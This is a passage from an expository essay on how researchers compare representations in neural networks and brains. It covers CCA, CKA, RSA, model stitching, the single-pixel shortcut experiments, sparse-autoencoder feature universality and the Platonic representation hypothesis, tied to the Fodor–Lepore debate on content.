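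Kornblith and colleagues showed why a similarity measure that is unaffected by invertible linear maps is a problem for wide layers. Suppose a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli, and the stimuli's activation vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. An invertible linear map can then turn these vectors into any other linearly independent set of the same size. The measure must therefore give both sets the same score against any third representation. With 500 pictures, it couldn't distinguish a trained layer of 512 units from 512 random numbers per picture.

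The worked example is close to this limit. Centring four stimuli leaves only three independent directions, so any two layers with two independent units each have at least one canonical correlation of 1. A layer with three independent units would score 1 with every other layer. The stretched copy's perfect score is correct, but with only four stimuli it is weak evidence.

Their other argument is that the usual training methods learn first along the directions in which activations vary most, so X and its stretched copy would probably learn different things from the same new example. Like Churchland's 1989 point about weights, this argument matters only if sameness of representation includes how a system will go on learning.

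Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten networks with the same ten-layer design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was in the same position. Guessing would give the right layer about 10 percent of the time. Linear CKA gave the right layer 99.3 percent of the time, and the versions of CCA and SVCCA did so between 1.4 and 15.1 percent of the time. The test assumes that layers in the same position are the most alike, which is plausible but not certain. All the measures did reasonably well on Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, so CCA does not fail on every kind of network.

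CKA then largely replaced CCA and SVCCA for comparing networks. Linear CKA is a form of CCA that weights each direction by how much the points vary along it. This weighting reduces the influence of noisy, low-variance directions, but a few high-variance ones can dominate the score.

### Joining the front of one network to the back of another

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi proposed a version in 2015, and *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) developed it into a general method. Researchers cut network 1 after one layer and network 2 after another, and join the front of the first to the back of the second:

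output = back₂(S(front₁(input)))

S is a simple joining layer, often linear. They train only S. If the joined network is nearly as accurate as network 2 was, the back of network 2 can evidently use the output of the front of network 1. Differences that S can undo don't affect the result. For example, S can join the stretched copy to the back of the original X just by dividing the second activation by five.

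Stitching therefore comes closer than the other measures to Williams's requirement that a system use its structure. But a successful join doesn't show that the two layers had similar activations. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined small image classifiers at layers that were far apart. The joined network could reach high accuracy when the front part of the first network ended at a later layer than the part it replaced. They suspected that the joining layer had produced activations that differed from the second network's usual ones but led to similar answers.

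For example, if the front of one network already encodes that a picture shows a dog, S only needs to produce some input that makes the back of the other output "dog". *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) also considers a least-squares fit, which chooses the map that best reproduces the second network's activations. Comparing the two kinds of fit can show whether a join succeeds because S translates the representation or because S produces the right output in some other way.

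| Measure | Changes it ignores | X and its stretched copy |
|---|---|---|
| Laakso–Cottrell | Shift, rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.62 |
| RSA with Euclidean distance and ranks | The same, and any change that keeps the distances in order | 0.67 |
| Linear CKA | Shift, rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.71 |
| Procrustes distance, after scaling | Shift, rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.56 (a perfect match is 0) |
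| CCA | Shift and any invertible linear map | 1 |
| Stitching with a linear layer | Whatever the joining layer can undo | No loss of accuracy |

### High scores from a single pixel

A high score can also come from features that two systems don't share. Dujmović and colleagues showed this with VGG-16, a standard design for image classifiers, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They trained one network on the ordinary pictures and others on copies with a single added pixel, whose location depended only on the picture's category. The others learned to rely entirely on the pixel, so they classified altered test pictures perfectly but were near chance on ordinary ones.

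In one version, Dujmović and colleagues chose the ten locations so that the distances between them followed the distances between categories in the ordinary network. If that network placed cats close to dogs, the pixels for cats and dogs were also close together. On the altered pictures, the RSA score between this pixel network and the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. Other arrangements of the pixels gave much lower scores.

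They obtained a similar result with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, after adding a small patch to the pictures the monkeys had seen. With suitably placed patches, a network that relied on the patch alone matched the recordings as well as a network trained on natural images did.

These matches could be considered built in, since the locations copied the distances they later had to match. In a further experiment, which partly answers this objection, Dujmović and colleagues used pictures from six categories and human brain scans. They placed the pixels according to the hierarchy of categories, without using the brain data. In one arrangement, the pixels for inanimate things were near the top and those for animate things near the bottom, with humans on the left and animals on the right. The resulting network correlated with the human data as well as an ordinary network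 did, and significantly better than a network with randomly placed pixels. Many real features probably follow such a hierarchy. Dogs and cats, for instance, resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an aeroplane.

On pictures without the pixel, the pixel networks had low RSA scores with both the ordinary network and the brain data, and their accuracy was very poor. Testing on several sets of stimuli and checking behaviour would therefore have been enough to show that they relied on the pixel. With a brain and natural photographs, however, nobody knows in advance which feature to remove. Dujmović and colleagues still recommend RSA for testing specific hypotheses, for example by comparing a brain's table with one based only on the brightness of the pictures.

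They also connect their results with Fodor and Lepore, whose debate with Churchland they say played an important part in the development of RSA. If content depends on what causes a state, the ordinary network and the pixel network represent different things. Someone who thinks relations among states fix content could reply that the two networks have the same representations. But the relations in the two networks match on altered pictures but not on ordinary ones, so this reply needs a principled way to choose the stimuli.

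### Outliers, noise and sample size

CKA has weaknesses too. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) calculates what happens when part of a set of points moves far away from the rest. The score falls towards a limit that depends partly on the proportion of points that stayed in place. If only one point out of 10,000 moves, the limit contains a factor of about 1/10,000, so two representations can be identical apart from one stimulus and still have a CKA close to 0.

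They then took the responses of a trained network's last hidden layer to 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and moved a group of these points in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between categories. CKA between the original and altered points soon fell to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier could still sort both sets with over 90 percent accuracy. Moving a single point could also lower the score drastically, but it had to move much further.

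In another experiment, Davari and colleagues retrained a network to change the CKA between its own layers while keeping its answers the same. They could make all the layers look alike or all look different. With linear CKA, accuracy was about 85.5 percent in both cases, compared with 85.9 percent originally. They also made the table of scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree, a carrot and a goblin, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

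Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications, but outliers had already misled researchers. Several studies had found that many late layers in very large networks were almost identical according to CKA. In 2022 Thao Nguyen and colleagues, who had reported the pattern themselves, traced it to a few dominant images.

Small samples inflate CKA. If two layers of 1,000 units each contain only independent random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, their linear CKA will be about 0.09 with 10,000 stimuli, 0.5 with 1,000, and 0.91 with 100. This happens because the sums in CKA include each stimulus's similarity with itself, which is always positive and, in a wide layer, much larger than its chance similarity with any other stimulus. RSA leaves out these self-similarities, so it doesn't have this problem.

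The original formula is therefore a poor choice for brain recordings with few stimuli and many channels. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a corrected estimate, which can range from −1 to 1. The corrected estimate still needs a reasonably large sample. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that most versions of CKA stabilized with 10,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but that the version using an RBF kernel with a small σ needed 30,000.

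Noise can also make similar representations look different. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) compares a representation with a copy that has large amounts of irrelevant noise spread across many units. If the original has k dimensions and there are P stimuli, CKA between the two can fall to around √(k/P) or lower, which is about 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 stimuli.

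### The choice of measure since 2025

Researchers have not settled on one replacement for CKA. *Mind over metrics*, an essay in The Transmitter by the neuroscientist Alex Williams, still calls linear CKA the de facto standard in machine learning and mentions a recent review that counted well over 30 methods. Williams recommends reporting several, chosen to suit the question. He also points out that measures of shape and measures of prediction capture different things. A model's activity may predict a brain's activity very well even if the brain's activity doesn't predict the model's.

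Unlike CKA, Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality, so two systems that are both close to a third can't be very far from each other. This is an advantage when comparing many networks and brain regions, because they can all be placed on a common map.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a high linear CKA guarantees a close Procrustes fit, provided that the fit allows for differences in scale. A CKA near 1 also guarantees that a regularised linear regression can predict one representation well from the other. But good prediction doesn't guarantee a high CKA. A linear map recovers X perfectly from its stretched copy, even though their CKA is only 0.71.

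How much the choice of measure matters in practice depends on how different the systems are. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) applied both CKA and RSA across many small regions of the brain, and their results had a correlation of 0.91. But CKA gave higher values than RSA in a region that responds to objects and lower values in the early visual areas. Either measure would have been suitable for studying the brain's broad organisation, but comparing those two regions would have required more care.

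*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (October 2026) found something similar with 27 representations, including trained models, fixed spectral features and controls. RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance ranked all 27 in much the same order, but they agreed much less on the sixteen that remained after the controls were removed. Much of the original agreement came from the easy distinction between controls and trained models. The choices left open within each measure, such as the distance used in RSA, could also change the results.

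This makes it hard to infer a shared mechanism from one high score. Grujičić (2024) argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that different choices within RSA lead to different conclusions about which mechanisms networks and brains share, and that the method provides no way to determine which of these mechanisms matters for recognising objects.

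Testing what networks do with their representations could help decide whether those representations are similar. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds a harder test to stitching, using images altered so that the front network responds to them as it does to the originals. The results can differ significantly from CKA on the same altered images, so a high CKA score does not replace stitching the networks together and testing them.

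Scores from different measures are more useful reported separately than averaged. For X and its stretched copy, we can tell from the separate scores of 1 and 0.71 that the two layers contain the same information but give different weight to its parts. We would learn nothing useful from the average. The layers are the same representation under a theory where content depends only on what a later layer can recover, but different representations under one where it depends on relative distance.

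## Universal representations in deep networks

Researchers who claim that different networks learn the same representations may mean that the networks have individual units that respond to the same inputs. They may instead mean that inputs are arranged in the same way in each network's activation space, even though no individual units match, or that the networks reach their answers by the same steps.

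The strength of the evidence also depends on how different the networks were to begin with. Fodor and Lepore asked about thinkers with different histories, beliefs and perhaps senses. Two networks that share a design, learn from the same pictures and differ only in their random starting weights have far more in common than any two people, so agreement between them does little to answer the challenge. Networks with different training data, designs or kinds of input are a harder test.

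### Matching units one by one

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, compared four image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. All four were trained on ImageNet and classified between 58.65 and 58.84 percent of the validation images correctly. Li and colleagues correlated each unit's activations across these images with those of every unit in the same layer of another network. They then paired the units in two ways. The first method matched each unit with the one it correlated with most strongly, even if several units shared the same match. The second matched units one-to-one to maximize the total correlation.

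Some of the 96 units in the first layer had almost exact counterparts in the other network, with correlations near 1, but others had none, and the worst matches had correlations of about 0.3. On average, the matches were closest in the first layer and weakest in the fourth.

The one-to-one method sometimes produced much worse pairs. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent faces where another uses five, which would leave the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. They also found that groups of units often covered the same directions in activation space even when individual units differed. For example, one network might have a unit for width and a unit for height, while another has a unit for their sum and a unit for their difference. If width and height vary equally and independently, no unit in one network correlates above about 0.71 with a unit in the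 other, yet the two pairs carry the same information.

This method partly answers Fodor and Lepore's complaint that we can match two networks' axes only by assuming that the axes mean the same thing. Li and colleagues matched units using only their responses to the same pictures, without needing to know what any unit stood for. But many units had no counterpart even in a network with the same design and training. Churchland was therefore right to stop relying on the axes, since a theory of content that needs shared axes would fail in the easiest case.

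In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues suggested that similar features, and similar circuits connecting them, form across different models and tasks. They called this universality. A feature here is a direction in activation space that corresponds to something identifiable, which may or may not be the direction of a single unit. They found detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture in several well-known image classifiers with different designs. This is a harder test of universality than comparing networks that differ only in their starting weights. But Olah and colleagues described universality as speculative, and a few simple visual features are not enough to show that networks also share features for dogs or bridges.

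### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many units respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more features to represent than it has units, so it spreads each feature across many units. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate them. It turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of feature activations z, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

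z = max(0, Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Training adjusts the weights E and D and the biases b and c to make the rebuilt vector ĥ close to h while keeping most of the numbers in z at zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction in the original activation space.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares sparse autoencoder features across language models. It pairs features that tend to be active on the same text, then applies SVCCA and RSA to the directions of the paired features. It reports that different models have similar feature spaces. This claim is mainly about how the features are arranged, so they need not be exactly the same as long as some transformation maps one set approximately onto the other. The scores cover only the paired features, so they could be high even if many other features had no match.

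Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported a more basic difficulty in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained autoencoders on the same activations from the same model, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features and were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent of the features appeared under different seeds.

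The language model was the same each time, so these differences come from the method of extracting features, not from how the model represents things. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to break activations down, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Two models that seem to share only 30 percent of their features may therefore overlap at least as much as two sets of features extracted from the same model.

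### Why differently started networks can agree

The arrangement of the points can be much more stable than the units or features. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explained why for deep linear networks, whose hidden units add up their weighted inputs and apply no squashing function. The simplest case has one input, one hidden unit and one output. If a is the weight into the hidden unit and b the weight out of it, the output is ab times the input. Suppose the correct output is s times the input. With a suitable unit of time, gradual training changes the weights at these rates:

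da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Therefore a² and b² both change at the rate 2ab(s − ab), and the difference between them stays constant. Let s be 1. If both weights start as small positive numbers, a² and b² stay almost equal, and both weights end near 1. If a starts at 5 and b at 0, the difference stays at 25, and training ends with a at about 5 and b at about 0.2. Both networks give the right output, but the hidden unit's activations are five times as large in the second, which is how network X differed from its stretched copy.

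In a larger network, the same thing can happen along many directions at once. When the starting weights are small, training almost completely determines how much each direction is stretched relative to the others. Only the rotation or reflection of the points can still vary between networks, which changes the activations of individual units but not the distances between points. Large random starting weights can instead give each network its own pattern of stretching.

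In simulations, two networks with small starting weights ended with very different responses from individual units but nearly identical similarity tables. Two networks with large starting weights ended with different tables, even though they had also learned to give the same outputs. Saxe and colleagues prove that any two networks that solve the task with the smallest possible weights must have the same table. In that case, the hidden layer's table multiplied by itself gives the table for the outputs, so matching outputs imply matching hidden distances, which isn't true in general.

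This may help to explain why Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks agreed closely whether they had three hidden units or ten, although those networks were not linear. It helps less with Fodor and Lepore's neighbours, who have had different experiences with dogs, because in the theory the final arrangement depends on how inputs and outputs go together in the training examples. Two networks trained on different examples may well end with different arrangements. Saxe and colleagues mention that people and monkeys have similar tables for the same pictures, and speculate that both may learn almost optimally in a common environment.

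### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn different tasks from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and networks supposedly recover the structure of the world behind them.

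A vision model and a language model can't receive the same input, so Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the pictures to one model and the captions to the other. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in the vision model's activation space, and for its caption, the ten nearest captions in the language model's. They then counted how many of the ten belonged together:

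score = average of |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

N(i) and N′(i) are the sets of nearest neighbours of item i in the two models, and k is the number of neighbours, here ten. If three of the ten match on average, the score is 0.3. With the study's 1,024 pairs, the score expected by chance is about 0.01. Unlike the Laakso–Cottrell measure, this score ignores the distance between two points except for whether one is among the other's nearest neighbours.

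The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours tended to match those of the vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks were also more like one another. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share distinctions that fit human judgments. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

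"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different networks' representations converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training a model on more tasks narrows the range of representations it can learn. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to reach it. Training may also favour simple solutions, especially in large networks. The result of Saxe and colleagues is an exact example of this, with small weights as the simple solution.

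Huh and colleagues also described an idealised case in which the convergence would be complete. Suppose a model learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. Under certain conditions, the best such model gives observations a and b vectors whose inner product (multiply them unit by unit and add up the results) equals, apart from a constant,

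PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b is the natural logarithm of the ratio P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)), where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If sand and sea each make up a tenth of observations and occur together a twentieth of the time, the ratio is 5 and the PMI is about 1.6. If every event in the world has exactly one picture and one description, the pictures occur together as often as the descriptions do, so the best vision model and the best language model have the same similarities.

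Real pictures and sentences don't correspond so neatly. It is hard to picture "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description of a solar eclipse leaves out most of the experience of watching one. Huh and colleagues expect models to align only as far as their inputs contain the same information. The correspondence is closer for colour. When the researchers arranged colours by how often they occur together in pictures, the layout roughly matched the one from language models, and both resembled the layout of human colour perception. This is a harder test than the 1998 colour experiments, in which every network learned the same colour names.

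But the hypothesis, if right, makes it harder to answer Williams's question of whether a language model represents colours or only the use of colour words. The more closely word use follows the world, the less we can tell from the structure of the model's representations which of the two it represents.

### Correcting for width and depth

More capable models usually have more layers and wider ones, and both can raise a similarity score without any real agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes an attempt to remove both effects. Wide layers inflate CKA when there are few stimuli, and in the Platonic experiments some layers had eight times as many units as there were picture–caption pairs. Extra layers raise the score because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest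 result. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, while two 40-layer models give 1,600 and so many more chances of a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each went with a random picture, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times to find the score τ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled comparisons exceed. The corrected score is

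(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if that is negative. An observed score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if τ is 0.4, but 0.47 if τ is 0.05.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. The researchers call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

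A correlation of 0.45 may still reflect a weak trend in the overall geometry. By these measures, better language models are not clearly more similar to vision models, though the models may still have something in common. The result fits poorly with Laakso and Cottrell's view that two points have the same content only if all their distances match. It fits better with the approach of Grindrod and colleagues, who compare words by their nearest neighbours.

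### Larger collections and newer models

Two models can easily agree on an item's ten nearest neighbours when the collection has only 1,024 items. If it contains only a few pictures of cars, both models will probably choose them as the neighbours of any car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) used a much larger collection in *Back into Plato's Cave*. Among millions of pictures, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car in another pose. The models then choose different neighbours, even though both choices are reasonable.

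With ten neighbours, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million, still far above the chance level of less than one in a million. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues set the neighbourhood to one percent of the collection, the score between vision and language stayed about the same as the collection grew. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

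For ImageNet pictures, longer captions improved agreement between vision and language models only up to a length of 100 to 250 words. At best, RSA scores between vision and language models were 51 to 58 percent of those between vision models, and CKA scores were 83 to 92 percent. The agreement was concentrated in the few high-variance directions that dominate CKA. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three main directions, RSA was 0.75, compared with 0.55 for all directions.

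One result fits their conclusion less well. Within single ImageNet classes, such as pictures of one breed of dog, RSA scores between vision and language models reached 77 to 85 percent of those between vision models, a larger share than for the whole collection. The differences between vision and language models therefore can't be only in fine detail.

The broad agreement still matters to the old dispute. The vision model, DINOv2, learned from unlabeled pictures and the language model learned from text, so their agreement can't come from shared labels. Two systems trained on different kinds of data can evidently both represent apples as more like pears than like hammers, though they may not agree about which apples are most alike. However, their training data are less independent than they look, because people took most of the photographs and wrote most of the text, and probably chose similar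 subjects for both.

Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models. Among the newest models, the trend partly continued on two older benchmarks but not on tests of reasoning and knowledge. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that the answer depends on the captions. They compared 21 language models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with how well the models agreed with a newer vision model, DINOv3. The correlation was 0.46 for short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for the long, careful captions in a collection called DOCCI. It was still 0.59 after they shortened the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, so the captions' quality seems to matter more than their length. Scores on a math test didn't correlate significantly with agreement.

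Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their results concern the broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues also found. With good captions, comparisons between vision and language models scored above 0.3. Comparisons between models of the same kind scored about 0.5.

The agreement between the models was strongest in later layers, though never in the last one. About 100 dimensions captured most of it, although the language models' layers had between 1,536 and 5,120. Most of the variation in either model is therefore not needed to match the other.

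### The same answer by different methods

Networks can share an arrangement of points and still use it differently. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that small networks can learn addition that wraps around, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 11 = 8, in at least two ways. Both methods represent the numbers as points around a circle. One adds the two numbers' angles, much as one would move the hand of a clock.

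The other method finds the midpoint between the two points. On a clock face, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies towards 4, and so does the midpoint of 2 and 6. The midpoint of 9 and 11 lies towards 10, which is on the same line through the centre. All of these pairs add up to 8 on the clock, so the line gives the answer. The method doesn't work for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre, so the network needs another way to handle them.

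Two networks can represent numbers as points on identical circles but use different methods. Comparing the distances between the points would then give a perfect score and miss the difference. To find it, one would have to examine later layers or change the activations and observe the effect.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda studied networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, for example to work out the result of reordering five objects twice. They concluded that all the networks used the same general method, which represents each element by matrices and multiplies them. But a group usually has several suitable families of matrices, and different networks used different families and learned them in different orders. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later studied the same problem in *Grokking Group Multiplication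 with Cosets* and argued for another method, based on the group's subgroups. So it can be hard to establish which algorithm even a very small network has learned.

Large language models also seem to be more alike in how they represent their inputs than in how they use them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that the similarity between models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters was concentrated in the layers before a decision, and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, while trained models had 0.612. An untrained network can preserve many of the similarities between its inputs, so untrained models can score high without any shared knowledge, and a score of 0.6 between trained models is not by itself evidence that training made their representations more similar.

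Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, directly compared the effects of activations across 23 language models from five families. For each word, they calculated the direction in a layer's activation space that, when added to the activations, most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They then compared how these directions were arranged in different models. In late layers, corrected CKA averaged 0.78 between models from different families, and 0.002 when they shuffled the words. Agreement rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

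They also fitted a rotation from one model to another using 6,000 words, then applied it to the vectors for 300 other words. The rotated vectors steered the second model 92 percent as well as vectors from the best linear map, which could also stretch the space. These models therefore seem to differ mostly by a rotation, and much less by the kind of stretching that separated X from its copy.

The most demanding test involved 19 image classifiers that had never received text. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation using the names of nearly 600 picture categories and tested it on 120 others. A language model's rotated vector for an object raised a classifier's score for that object above its scores for almost all other categories. Vectors from the classifiers could steer a language model in the same way.

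These systems differed in design, data and kind of input, so they come much closer to Fodor and Lepore's case than networks that differ only in their starting weights. The test also meets part of Williams's demand that a system use its structure, because the vectors changed what the models did. But the classifiers had learned categories that people chose and named, and fitting the rotation required hundreds of known pairs. The vectors also describe only the average effect of a small change in activation. Two models could respond to that change in the same way and still compute their answers by different steps.
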